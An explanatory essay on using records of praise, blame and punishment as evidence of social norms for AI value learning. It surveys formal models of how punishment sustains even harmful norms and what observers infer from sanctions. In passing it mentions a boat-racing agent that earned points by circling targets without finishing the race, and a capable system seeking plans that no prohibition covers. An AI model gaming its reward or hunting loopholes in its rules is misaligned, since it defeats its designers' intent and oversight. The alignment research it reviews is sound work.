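# Records of reward, blame and punishment as evidence of human norms for AI value learning

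## What a sanction record is and why an AI might learn from one

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer from data what people want or approve of, so that its designers need not write it all down in advance. The data may be choices people make, scores they give to a system's answers, or principles they state. Records of people praising, blaming and punishing one another could also serve. Courts keep files of convictions, online forums keep vote counts and lists of banned users, and anthropologists keep notes on who shamed whom and for what. An AI system might learn from such records which rules a community holds its members to. This leaves open how well the records support that inference, and the separate, harder question of whether the rules also show what people care about.

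A sanction is a response, sometimes a very slight one, that rewards or penalises someone for their conduct. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines sanctions as utterances or actions that convey social approval or disapproval. Its examples range from gossip and the honk of a car horn to the loss of a job and coercion by the state.

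Suppose a man steps in front of a woman in a post office queue, and she tells him to go to the back. Researchers call this second-party punishment, because the punisher is the person the act wronged. Another customer, who is ahead of them both, shakes his head at the man. This is third-party punishment, because the act did not harm that customer. If the man apologises and goes to the back, and the clerk later thanks him, the thanks are a positive sanction. A learner has some reason to treat the two punishers differently, since the woman may only be defending her own place in the queue, which the other customer had no need to do. Institutions can combine the two kinds of punishment. In medieval Iceland, as Leibo and colleagues recount, courts decided who was guilty but left the injured party to collect the fine, and a victim too weak to collect could sell the claim to someone stronger.

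A sanction record is any stored trace of sanctions. Most of what happened in the post office is gone within a minute unless somebody records it. The branch manager might write a line in the incident book, or a bystander might post the story online, where four hundred strangers vote on who was in the wrong.

The rule against jumping the queue is a social norm, meaning a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow and expect people to be sanctioned for breaking. Scholars disagree about this definition, and the disagreement affects what a record can show. A value is what people care about or endorse on reflection. The customers may value fairness, their own time or a quiet morning, but they enforce the same norm in each case. They might keep enforcing it even if most of them would privately prefer a ticket machine.

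### The case for learning from sanctions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Designers say what they want by writing a reward function, a rule that gives a number to every action in every state of the world, but they leave things out. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, it learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that such gaps are routine and largely unavoidable, and that lawyers and economists have been studying the same problem in contracts for decades.

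They compare reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. People rarely, if ever, manage to write one. They cannot foresee every contingency, and some that they do foresee would cost too much to spell out or be impossible for a court to verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge fill it. For example, an order for a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers do not think of everything, engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to make a machine learn some things.

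Human contracts work anyway. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, this is because the written terms are only part of the agreement, and the surrounding community supplies and enforces the rest as implied terms. For example, a robot might earn reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path after training, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not mention vases. A person paid per box, under a contract that does not mention vases either, walks around it. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation, or feel ashamed.

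On this account, the mover's common sense is a sense of which actions the community will sanction. No fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" could replace it. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and there is no time to go around, nobody will mind if the vase breaks. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods, they may mind very much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing one community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, so they want machines that can predict how a community would judge an act, whatever its norms, and that count a predicted judgement of "wrongful" against the act.

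The second half of that proposal is a substitute for the fear of dismissal and the guilt that a human mover feels and a machine lacks. The paper concedes that outside penalties such as dismissal are hard to apply to AI, and proposes an internal cost as the counterpart of shame. The method therefore depends entirely on how well the robot predicts the community's reaction. A robot that wrongly expects the community not to mind will break the vase without hesitation, so the data it learned from matters a great deal. The 2018 paper sets out a research agenda and leaves the choice of data open.

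A less ambitious argument for learning norms starts from what could go badly wrong. Learning values has two parts, learning what to do and learning what not to do. Ordinary AI research keeps making progress on the first, but catastrophe comes from ignorance of the second. If AI systems reliably refrain from what people forbid, humans stay in charge, keep correcting and improving their machines, and have time to work out what they value. People also demonstrably learn norms, whereas nobody has managed to write down human values. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things long before they could defend a moral theory. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that reading norms is necessary for alignment. The argument here is that following norms might be enough to avert disaster, even if the system does not share human values.

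That claim has weak points. Norms limit conduct but don't identify a single best action, so they fit awkwardly into methods that maximise a score. A capable system with its own goal may also look for the nearest plan that no prohibition quite covers, and it will probably find one if its norms stay fixed while the world changes. Some norms also require action, such as helping an injured stranger, so a list of prohibitions would leave them out.

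Punishments matter to this argument because prohibitions are hard to learn by watching what people do. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, points out that when a prohibition works, an observer usually does not see the forbidden act and cannot tell whether a rule or something else prevents it. Newcomers to a country learn rules like "do not stare at someone you pass by" slowly, by breaking them. Someone who has never seen a person jump the queue does not know whether a rule forbids it, but the first scolding is good evidence that one does. Humans seem to start picking up and producing such evidence very early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a tendency from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce local norms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which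 young children spontaneously criticised others for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they had just learned.

Part of the 2018 argument is out of date. The robot with the vase had only its reward function, while current systems start from a vast quantity of human writing. Leibo and colleagues observe that a language model has already learned that a stray candy wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a stray phone, and that a user can tell it to clean a room as a human janitor would. When such a system fails, they think, it has usually departed from the role it is meant to play. The vase is therefore a weaker illustration, but the conclusion is less affected, because a model that has learned that people generally dislike breakage may still have to learn the norms of a particular workplace or forum, and norms can change quickly.

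For that reason, Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to keep learning from the sanctions of the communities they serve, and they ask for sanction records in particular. A system with logs of moderators' past decisions could see what got people banned, and so learn from humans correcting each other as well as from its own mistakes. They also describe how this kind of learning went wrong with the chatbot Tay, which had no way to judge whose approval to trust when a group of users set out together to teach it to speak offensively.

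*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes letting an AI agent's experience among humans shape how it resolves conflicts between objectives, instead of prescribing every trade-off. It notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's evaluations of a model's answers shape its later behaviour, already draws on this idea. A rater's low score is in effect a sanction on the model. Records of people sanctioning other people cover situations that raters have never evaluated. Researchers have also begun to train artificial agents directly on sanctions.

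### Three accounts of a norm

What an AI could learn from such records depends on what a norm is. *Norms*, by Williams and Gibbs, describes a norm as a shared definition of desirable behaviour, as opposed to a statistical average of conduct. Hardly anyone in this debate thinks a norm is simply what most people do, but accounts differ beyond that.

One family of accounts puts sanctions into the definition. Leibo and colleagues call behaviour normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it mainly because of precedent, and generic if it holds across a large group who are mostly strangers to one another. One family's rule about washing hands on coming home is therefore not a norm, however strictly the parents enforce it. The theory models a person as something like a language model that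 asks what someone like me does in a situation like this, and it defines sensitivity to sanctions by an inequality:

p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

Here p is the probability that the person does a after observing o, m is the person's memory, and z is the picture of the situation that the person forms from o and m. The altered memory m′ is the same as m except that at least one remembered instance of the act now has a sanction attached. A person is sensitive to that sanction if the change makes the act less likely. The formula does not require that the sanction fell on this person; hearing about it is enough. So complaining to a friend about the president's conduct counts as a sanction, even though the president never hears of it.

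Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that a reward in reinforcement learning is a number that comes from outside the agent, whereas a sanction is a message, and the hearer has to learn from the culture whether it expresses approval or disapproval. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Inuit group in northern Canada, she repeatedly missed her hosts' warnings about displays of emotion, so they had to give stronger and stronger ones. An AI system reading records from an unfamiliar community could miss warnings in the same way.

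If a norm is a pattern of sanctioning, a full record of a community's sanctions would contain its norms, and a partial record would be a sample. As with any sample, its reliability would depend on its size, who collected it, and whether it came from society at large or from one small circle. The post office manager's note shows only that somebody objected once, and it takes many such notes, about people who do not know each other, to establish a pattern.

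The idea of defining norms by sanctions is older than this theory, and so are the objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) attributes an early version to Robert Axelrod and James Coleman, and objects that some norms carry no sanctions and that people often comply when they are anonymous and have nothing to fear. People may also obey some rules, such as a ban on naked sunbathing, only to avoid the penalty, whatever they expect others to do. Another objection applies directly to records. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose again and again whether to cooperate, a player can punish only by refusing to cooperate, which is also the offence, so an observer who sees a refusal cannot tell whether it is a punishment or an offence.

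Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of expectations instead. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, this normative expectation must include the belief that others may punish or reward them. For the rest, the expectation alone is enough, and Bicchieri says that social norms "may not be enforced at all".

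A norm of this kind can exist without producing any sanctions to record. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They had norms of sharing and of returning favours, but went to great lengths to avoid situations where those norms applied. They hunted alone and in secret so as not to have to share the catch, and mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. The norms explain this behaviour, even though nobody broke them and so nobody had cause to punish.

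Sanctions can also mislead about how much people support a norm. In another of Bicchieri's examples, many women who wear a veil may dislike it and not believe that anyone ought to wear one. Yet each sees the others wearing it, assumes they do so out of conviction, and concludes that they expect her to wear one too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most people reject a norm but believe that most others support it. On Bicchieri's account, then, a sanction record is evidence for only one part of a norm, that some people expect compliance and will act on that expectation. Someone would have to ask people to find out how many others share the expectation and whether they are right about what others think. If a record contains no sanctions, the norm may be strong, may have died out, or may never have existed.

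In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) define norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour, and values as what people care about. They argue that the usual data about people don't separate the two from each other or from much else. Someone may put career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and neither their behaviour nor a list of their preferences shows which. They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that record the reasons for a choice along with the choice itself. This helps to separate what people would endorse on reflection from fads, addictions and pressure.

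Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a language model interviewed people about how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some began with a verdict, such as telling her not to do it because of the Bible. When the interviewer asked what they were paying attention to, they spoke of giving her the chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is a good result for a procedure, but people can find a procedure fair even if it hasn't identified what they value. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

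By this standard, a sanction record is raw material. Its one clear use is to help identify norms. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a norm may differ from other rules in that a community practises or accepts it, and sanctions are a sign of practice. But a sanction is also social pressure, which a thick model is meant to filter out when representing people's values. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an automated moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed. A system that learned from the log of those bans would learn to repeat them. To infer a value from the log, it would need the reasons people gave for the bans and some evidence that they stand by those reasons.

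The first and third accounts disagree about more than definitions. Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is a hidden core of shared values to find. They argue that societies hold together because norms and institutions let people who disagree deeply live side by side, and that an AI system does well to fit in with those norms. They acknowledge a drawback, since people once considered slavery appropriate, and they say that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good". Edelman and colleagues think a system that could not tell a norm from an endorsed value would miss what matters most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise a problem for both accounts. People form many of their preferences by anticipating how others will react, so someone asked what they value may answer with the local norm.

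### From an act to a value

An AI system that infers values from sanction records relies on a chain of six steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Someone acts: a man jumps the queue. Where everyone obeys a norm, or avoids the situations it covers, there is no breach and the norm leaves no trace.

2. Someone notices. People watch some places and some kinds of person more closely than others, so the same conduct can be visible in one case and invisible in the next.

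3. Someone responds with a sanction. A witness may let a real offence pass, punish a person who did nothing wrong, or enforce a rule that he privately rejects.

4. Someone records the sanction. Record-keepers store arrests and bans far more often than frowns, and they seldom store the sanctioning opportunities that people let go, meaning the cases in which someone could have sanctioned an act and did not.

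5. A reader, human or machine, takes the sanction as a sign that the act broke a norm. The punisher may have been reacting to something else, such as an old grudge or the offender's accent.

6. The reader takes the norm as a sign of what people value. A group may enforce a rule that most of its members would give up on reflection, or a "silly rule", such as a dress code, whose observance has no direct material effect on anyone else.

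## Models of which norms punishment can keep in place

The last step in that chain, from an enforced norm to something people value, would be safer if groups enforced only rules that benefited someone. Formal models give little support to the assumption that they do. In most of these models, the penalty for breaking a norm keeps it in place, and its benefits to the group hardly matter. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) points out that sociologists and economists who agree on little else have tended to hold that people enforce norms because the norms are useful, either to society or to the enforcers.

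### Punishing people who fail to punish

The title of a 1992 paper by the cultural evolution theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson states the best-known result of this kind: *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In their model, members of a group meet repeatedly. In each round, they first choose whether to give up some of their payoff to follow a practice, such as contributing to a common store, and can then give up more to punish one another. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time.

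When most members of a group punish anyone who breaks a rule, breaking it saves a little effort but brings punishment from many people, so members do better by following it. But punishing is also a burden, and members who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others enjoy the same orderly group with less of that burden. In the words of Henrich and Boyd (2001), people who punish defectors "provide a public good", and others can exploit it. Punishing may spread at first if the punishers themselves gain enough from it, but it then stalls at a modest level.

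Boyd and Richerson overcame this obstacle with "moralists", who follow the rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Where moralists are common, a member who stops punishing gets punished too, so even a reluctant member does better to continue. As long as nearly everyone complies, there is little punishing to do.

This reasoning holds for any rule, whether "share your catch", "never share your catch" or "cut yourself once a month", as long as the punishment hurts more than compliance does.

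Henrich and Boyd found the recursive part of this account unsatisfactory because each level of punishment needs another to punish those who don't take part, without end. Punishing people who fail to punish, the first of these added levels, is familiar. *punishing non punishers*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against disapproving of people merely because they refuse to condemn someone, since this can keep in place an arrangement that harms everybody.

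Noblit and Hadfield (2023), in *Normative Conflict and Normative Change*, restate the 1992 result as a contest between two norms. Everyone in a group of n people follows norm 1 and punishes anyone who does not. A lone dissenter follows norm 2 and punishes all the others in return. Norm 2 can spread only if

(c₁ − b₁/n) − (c₂ − b₂/n) > (n − 1)(p + k)

Here c is what a person loses by following a norm, and b is the benefit that one person's compliance produces, which the whole group shares equally. The dissenter loses p when punished by one opponent and k when punishing one. The left side is what the dissenter privately saves by switching, and the right side is the dissenter's total loss from punishing everyone else and being punished by them. Neither side includes the switch's effect on the other members.

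Suppose that twenty people follow a rule that lowers each person's payoff by 3 and helps nobody. Following another rule would lower each person's payoff by only 1, and each person's compliance would produce a benefit of 20, shared equally among the members. If everyone switched, each would go from losing 3 to gaining 19. But someone who switches alone gains only 3 and faces nineteen opponents, so mild disapproval from each of them is enough to keep the bad rule in place, as long as p and k together come to more than about 0.16.

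In a 2022 model, *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm has to be costly to the individual but need not help the group. Noblit and Hadfield object that real groups have a great many beneficial norms. They doubt that foresight explains this, since people often cannot say what their practices are good for, and deliberate attempts to improve institutions often fail. The usual explanation is competition between groups, in which those with harmful norms die out or lose wars to their neighbours. Such competition is slow, so it gives little reason to think that a recent rule, such as one an online forum adopted last year, is beneficial.

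Noblit and Hadfield found a way for a better norm to prevail within a single group. It requires a reformer whose hostility harms a member more than that of all the others combined. This advantage must also come from the new practice itself, not from organised allies. They call these assumptions "highly restrictive".

Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, disputes the "anything else" in Boyd and Richerson's title. In Fowler's model, people can stay out of the common activity and receive a fixed payoff, as a hunter might hunt alone instead of joining a party. Without punishers, the population cycles. Contributors do well until free riders join them, the shares shrink until staying out yields more, and then contributors can return. When Fowler adds punishers, who contribute and punish both free riders and contributors who do not punish, they can invade a population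 of people who stay out, and the only stable population consists entirely of punishers. This holds only if contributing yields more, after its cost, than staying out does, so when people can opt out, punishment cannot sustain an activity that leaves them no better off than opting out.

This reply is stronger when people can leave easily. A member of a hobby forum can close the page, while a prisoner cannot leave and a villager may have to give up home and family. The reply also applies to the activity as a whole rather than to each rule. People who benefit from hunting together may put up with a harmful rule about who eats first, as long as they are still better off than they would be hunting alone. A log of bans from a forum with many rivals is therefore some evidence that its rules, taken together, suit the members who remain, but it is weak evidence about any single rule. *Peer punishment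 promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports a 2017 experiment in which laboratory groups also used punishment to maintain harmful norms.

### What a useless rule can do for a group

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that silly rules help members who can leave a group tell whether it is worth staying in.

The example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The arrows are 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, sized to their owner's height, and have only dark feathers. The men smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and keep the arrows warm afterwards. They also make far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that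 learned the craft by working out which steps make an arrow fly well would probably not smoke the feathers and would make far fewer arrows.

One Awá man makes his arrows differently from the others, 2.3 metres long and with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the mockery as the best evidence that the usual way of making arrows is a rule and not only a habit. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and only women work with them, to make headbands and bracelets that men wear in rituals. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would break rules that matter a great deal to the people around it. The evidence is somewhat ambiguous, though, because the villagers may be mocking the man as much as his arrows. He is the only one who does not socialise with the rest of the village, and the ethnographers treat his arrows as one more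 sign of his estrangement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast silly rules like these with important ones, such as a speed limit, which directly benefit someone else when a person follows them. They stress that the Awá do not find their own rules silly.

Their model is meant to explain why a group might be better off with such rules. All members know the rules. In each interaction, two members meet and are randomly assigned the roles of victim and bystander. A rule-breaker from outside the group decides whether to obey the rule that applies. Some members, the punishers, always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small payoff in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. The rule-breaker therefore knows whether the bystander will punish a violation, and obeys only if so. The victim gains 1 if the rule-breaker obeys an important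 rule and loses 1 if he breaks it. Silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff.

Members can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. Apart from the cost of signalling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share. Each member starts with two numbers, α and β, and estimates the share as α/(α + β). She updates this estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, which here adds one to α for every punisher she meets and one to β for every non-punisher. Starting values of 30 and 20 give an estimate of 60%, as do 1.2 and 0.8, but meeting one non-punisher lowers the first estimate to 59% and the second to 40%. A member who starts with the smaller values may therefore leave a group that was worth staying in.

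Silly rules give her more meetings to learn from, because they add interactions without replacing the important ones. If nine interactions in ten are silly, she sees ten bystanders for every important interaction and has something at stake in only one of the ten. If signalling is free, more silly rules are always better. As the share of silly interactions approaches one, she can learn almost exactly how many punishers there are before she risks anything.

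Signalling usually has a cost, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members at a range of signalling costs, with a thousand groups for each setting. They began with groups in which 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already confident of this, so members learned nothing from silly rules, which only did harm. At a cost of 0.02 per signal, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. When nine in ten interactions are silly, a punisher signals ten times for each important interaction, at a total cost of 0.2. A victim's expected gain from the important interaction is also 0.2 (a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1), and the punisher is the victim only half the time. At a cost of 0.0005 per signal, the total for ten signals is only 0.005.

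The results changed when members were unsure how many of the group were punishers. With 60% punishers as before, but with members starting from the uncertain belief of 1.2 and 0.8, silly rules helped groups survive as long as members lost little by signalling. About 75% of the groups in which nine interactions in ten involved silly rules still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, so that members did better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up after a few time steps, while groups with fewer took much longer.

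So a rule that benefits nobody directly can still serve a group by showing its members whether enforcement works before anything important depends on it. But we still can't infer from the enforcement that the group values what the rule requires. The group benefits from having some rules that take little effort to enforce, and a ban on dark feathers would have done as well as a ban on bright ones. The model also leaves out the effort of obeying, because the rule-breakers are not members of the group. For the Awá, who spend hours working on their arrows, obeying may take more effort than enforcing. In a later study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the rules applied to artificial agents that had to learn both to comply and to enforce.

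Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI system could make if it did not distinguish silly rules from important ones. It might expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, although silly rules can differ for no reason and important ones tend not to. It might also treat every enforced rule as equally important. That would do little harm until the system could not follow all the rules at once, when it would break a rule about safety as readily as one about dress. Punishments would not help the system tell the two kinds apart, at least in this model, because punishers are just as willing to enforce silly rules as important ones.

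### How a few believers can make everyone enforce

Boyd and Richerson show that a bad norm can last once everybody enforces it, but they do not explain how a group would come to enforce a norm that nearly all its members privately rejected. Centola and colleagues built a model of how this could happen and named it after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes".

People comply with a norm they dislike because they fear the consequences of breaking it, but this fear does not readily explain why they would press others to comply. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply only to fit in worry that others can tell, and that enforcing the norm is an easy way to look sincere. A first-year student who dislikes heavy drinking may therefore jeer at someone who stays sober. Punishing others for breaking a norm that the punisher privately rejects is called false enforcement.

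The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few are true believers in the norm, who never give way, and the rest are sceptics who would rather be rid of it. Each sceptic watches the neighbours and follows two rules:

comply if (F − A)/N > S

enforce if (F − A)/N > S + K

F is the number of neighbours pressing for the norm, A is the number pressing against it, and N is the total number of neighbours. S is the strength of the sceptic's own conviction, which varies between 0 and 0.38. K is the extra burden of enforcing, set at 0.125, or one neighbour in eight. Believers enforce only while enough of their neighbours disobey to justify that burden. At the start, all agents act on their own beliefs and nobody enforces anything.

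Centola and colleagues simulated five believers among 995 sceptics. When every agent could see every other, the norm did not spread, because five believers in a thousand agents put too little pressure on anyone. It also failed to spread when the believers were scattered at random over a grid. But when the five stood close together, it spread through almost the whole population. A sceptic with three believers as neighbours feels a pressure of 3/8, or 0.375, which is enough to make anyone with a conviction below 0.25, about two-thirds of the sceptics, enforce the norm. Once these sceptics enforce it, others further out also have three neighbours pressing them, and the norm spreads across the grid. The believers stop enforcing when everyone around them complies, and the sceptics maintain the norm without them.

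Adding an equal number of fanatical opponents did not stop the cascade. Replacing more than a tenth of the local ties with random ones stopped it, because sceptics then saw a more representative sample of the population and could tell how unpopular the norm was. Such a sample would be of less use to an AI system used only after the cascade is complete, when even a full record of the population shows nearly everyone enforcing the norm.

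In a further experiment, sceptics came to believe in the norm after enforcing it for long enough. By time step 80 everyone except the original believers was enforcing it. Then the weakest sceptics began to convert. Since they no longer had anything to hide, they stopped pressuring their neighbours, which eased the pressure on everyone else. The norm collapsed around step 560, and by step 600 two-thirds of the population refused to comply. Enforcement was most widespread when the norm had the fewest believers, so anyone who judged its support by counting sanctions would have thought support was falling when it was rising.

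This reversal follows from the model's assumption that only impostors need to prove their sincerity. Centola and colleagues call their model "highly specific" and know of no empirical study that clearly favours its mechanism over the alternatives. Two other papers offer some support. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) describes a different model in which most agents also end up enforcing a norm they do not endorse, if they are closed to other opinions but act largely on what they think others expect. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, report false enforcement in the laboratory. Field evidence is harder to get because an impostor who enforces convincingly looks like a believer to both neighbours and researchers.

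Such a norm is much harder to break if people really punish dissent than if they only imagine that others would. When the threat is imagined, one open dissenter may be enough. In the language-model simulations in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), one agent in a conforming group declared its opposition to the norm and asked whether others shared its concerns. Honest disagreement then spread in fewer than 26% of cases with seven of the eight models tried, and in 48% with GPT-4o. People in the same position are known to change their behavior quickly, so a society simulated in this way would probably look more stable than a real one.

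### Why an obeyed rule leaves an empty record

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a potential rule-breaker obeys when the bystander is a punisher and offends when the bystander is not. Punishers therefore never have anything to punish, and other bystanders do nothing. A record of bystanders' punishments would be blank both for a group made up entirely of punishers, where nobody offends, and for a group without any, where everybody does. An AI system could tell the two groups apart only if its data included the occasions when someone could have broken the rule, and what happened on each. Group members learn from the punishers' signals, which a court file or a moderation log is unlikely to contain.

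Real offenders sometimes misjudge the bystanders, so real records do contain some punishments. Such misjudgements are probably most common where a rule is new, unclear or unevenly enforced. If so, a record of punishments will overrepresent rules of that kind and underrepresent the ones that everybody takes for granted. The Awá ethnographers' best evidence was the mockery of one man's strange arrows. If he had used dark feathers like everyone else, there would have been no mockery to record, and the ethnographers would have had to guess from the smoke and the unused arrows that a rule existed.

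## What an observer can infer from a punishment

The villagers who mocked the Awá man's arrows may have been mocking the man rather than his arrows. Many entries in a sanction record are ambiguous in this way, because people punish for their own reasons as well as for what someone did. An observer who wants to know whether an act broke a norm therefore also has to assess the punisher's motives.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a formal model of how observers draw conclusions from a punishment and tested it on more than 1,200 people. Their opening example is from the spring of 2024, when American universities broke up student protests and suspended the protesters. Some onlookers concluded that the protests had violated the norms of campus life. Others learned nothing about the protests and concluded instead that the universities' leaders were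 biased against the students' position. Radkani and colleagues argue that both groups may have been reasoning correctly from different starting beliefs.

### Inferring the act and the authority together

The model is an inverse planning model. People have a rough theory of how others choose actions to get what they want, and they use it to infer what someone wants from what that person does. Someone who sees a neighbour walk past the nearest bakery to a more distant one infers that she prefers the bread there. Similarly, someone who sees an authority punish can ask what kind of authority, facing what kind of act, would have chosen that response.

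The observer imagines the authority comparing several responses, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. Each response p has a total utility:

U(p) = α_target · U_target(p) + α₀ · α_justice · U_justice(p) + α₁ · α_self · U_self(p)

The U terms are consequences of the response, and the α terms beside them are the weights that this authority gives to those consequences. (α₀ and α₁ are constants that put the terms on a common scale.)

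- U_self is what the authority gains or loses by responding. It is positive if, say, the authority keeps the goods it confiscates, and negative if punishing is costly. The weight α_self runs from 0 to 1 and measures selfishness.
- U_target is the harm to the person punished. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative the harsher the punishment. The weight α_target runs from −0.5, for an authority that wants to hurt this person, to 0.5, for one that wants to protect them.
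- U_justice measures proportion. It is highest when the harm to the target matches the wrongness of the act, and falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh. The weight α_justice runs from 0 to 1.

The wrongness of the act appears only in U_justice. If an authority does not care about proportion at all, α_justice is zero and wrongness drops out of the sum, so an observer can learn nothing about the act from the authority's choice.

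The observer also allows for some error, and assumes that the authority picks each response with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(p)). The larger β is, the more reliably the authority picks the response with the highest total. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's new beliefs:

P(wrongness, α | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α) × P(wrongness, α)

Here α stands for the three weights together. The first term on the right is the chance that such an authority would respond this way to such an act, and the second is how plausible the observer found that combination beforehand. The observer revises all four beliefs at once, so the same punishment can change their opinion of the act, the authority, or both. This requires only that observers imagine authorities think this way, whether or not real authorities do.

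### Experiments in invented societies

Radkani and colleagues made up societies, acts and punishments to control what participants believed at the start. In one scenario, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants first rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, on seven-point scales. They then answered the same questions three more times, each time supposing that the authority had chosen a different one of the three responses.

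In study 1, 358 American adults each read six scenarios. One described an authority who cared about justice, and another described an authority who did not particularly care about it. Three gave information only about the act, presenting it as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong. The last gave no information about the authority or the act.

Participants generally thought an act more wrong if the authority punished it. The difference was largest, at 1.28 points, when they knew nothing about the act but believed the authority cared about justice. In that case, a harsh punishment also made the act seem 0.61 points worse than a mild one did. When the scenario presented the act as harmless, punishment made a difference of only about 0.3 points.

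Radkani and colleagues report that punishment "failed to communicate wrongness" when the authority did not particularly care about justice, but their coefficients suggest that the effect shrank by a little under half, to about 0.7 points. The authority was described rather mildly, so participants may have kept some trust in it, and punishment by an openly corrupt authority might have conveyed less. Radkani and Saxe (2023) found a similar drop in an earlier version with 100 participants, also called *What people learn from punishment*. Those participants were also much more likely to answer "I don't know" about the act when the authority had no interest in justice.

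When participants knew that an act was wrong, an authority who punished it seemed to them 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. When they knew that the act was harmless, the punisher seemed about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. An authority who did nothing about a wrong act seemed to favour the offender.

In Study 2, with 535 participants, the authority was either an ally or a competitor of the target. Participants learned somewhat more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor did not, because both responses were unexpected given the relationship. The effect was small, and in one of the two relevant conditions it narrowly missed statistical significance. It still suggests that a moderator's ban on a friend is better evidence of a norm than a ban on a rival, although few records include such relationships.

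Study 3, with 361 participants, varied whether punishing left the authority worse or better off. Participants saw authorities who punished against their own interest as less selfish and more just. But the scenarios stated whether the act was wrong, so the authority's gain had little room to affect beliefs about the act. *The motive matters* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2024) came closer to testing that effect by comparing two punishment schemes with identical outcomes for the person facing punishment. One scheme could benefit the punisher and the other a third party. Only the scheme that could benefit the punisher reduced the stigma of selfish behaviour, and it was less effective at getting people to comply. Residents of a town that depends on its parking fines may therefore learn less from them about how to park considerately.

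With settings fitted to study 1 alone, the inverse-planning model predicted how average beliefs would change in studies 2 and 3, with correlations of 0.87 for wrongness, 0.90 for bias, 0.77 for the justice motive and 0.65 for selfishness. Simpler models, which tied each judgement directly to the harm done to the target or to the authority's gain, did worse on all four, reaching at most 0.70 for wrongness and 0.45 for the justice motive. These correlations are with averages over many people, so they do not show that any one person reasons as the model does. The participants were all English-speaking adults in the United States, and they were judging imaginary people.

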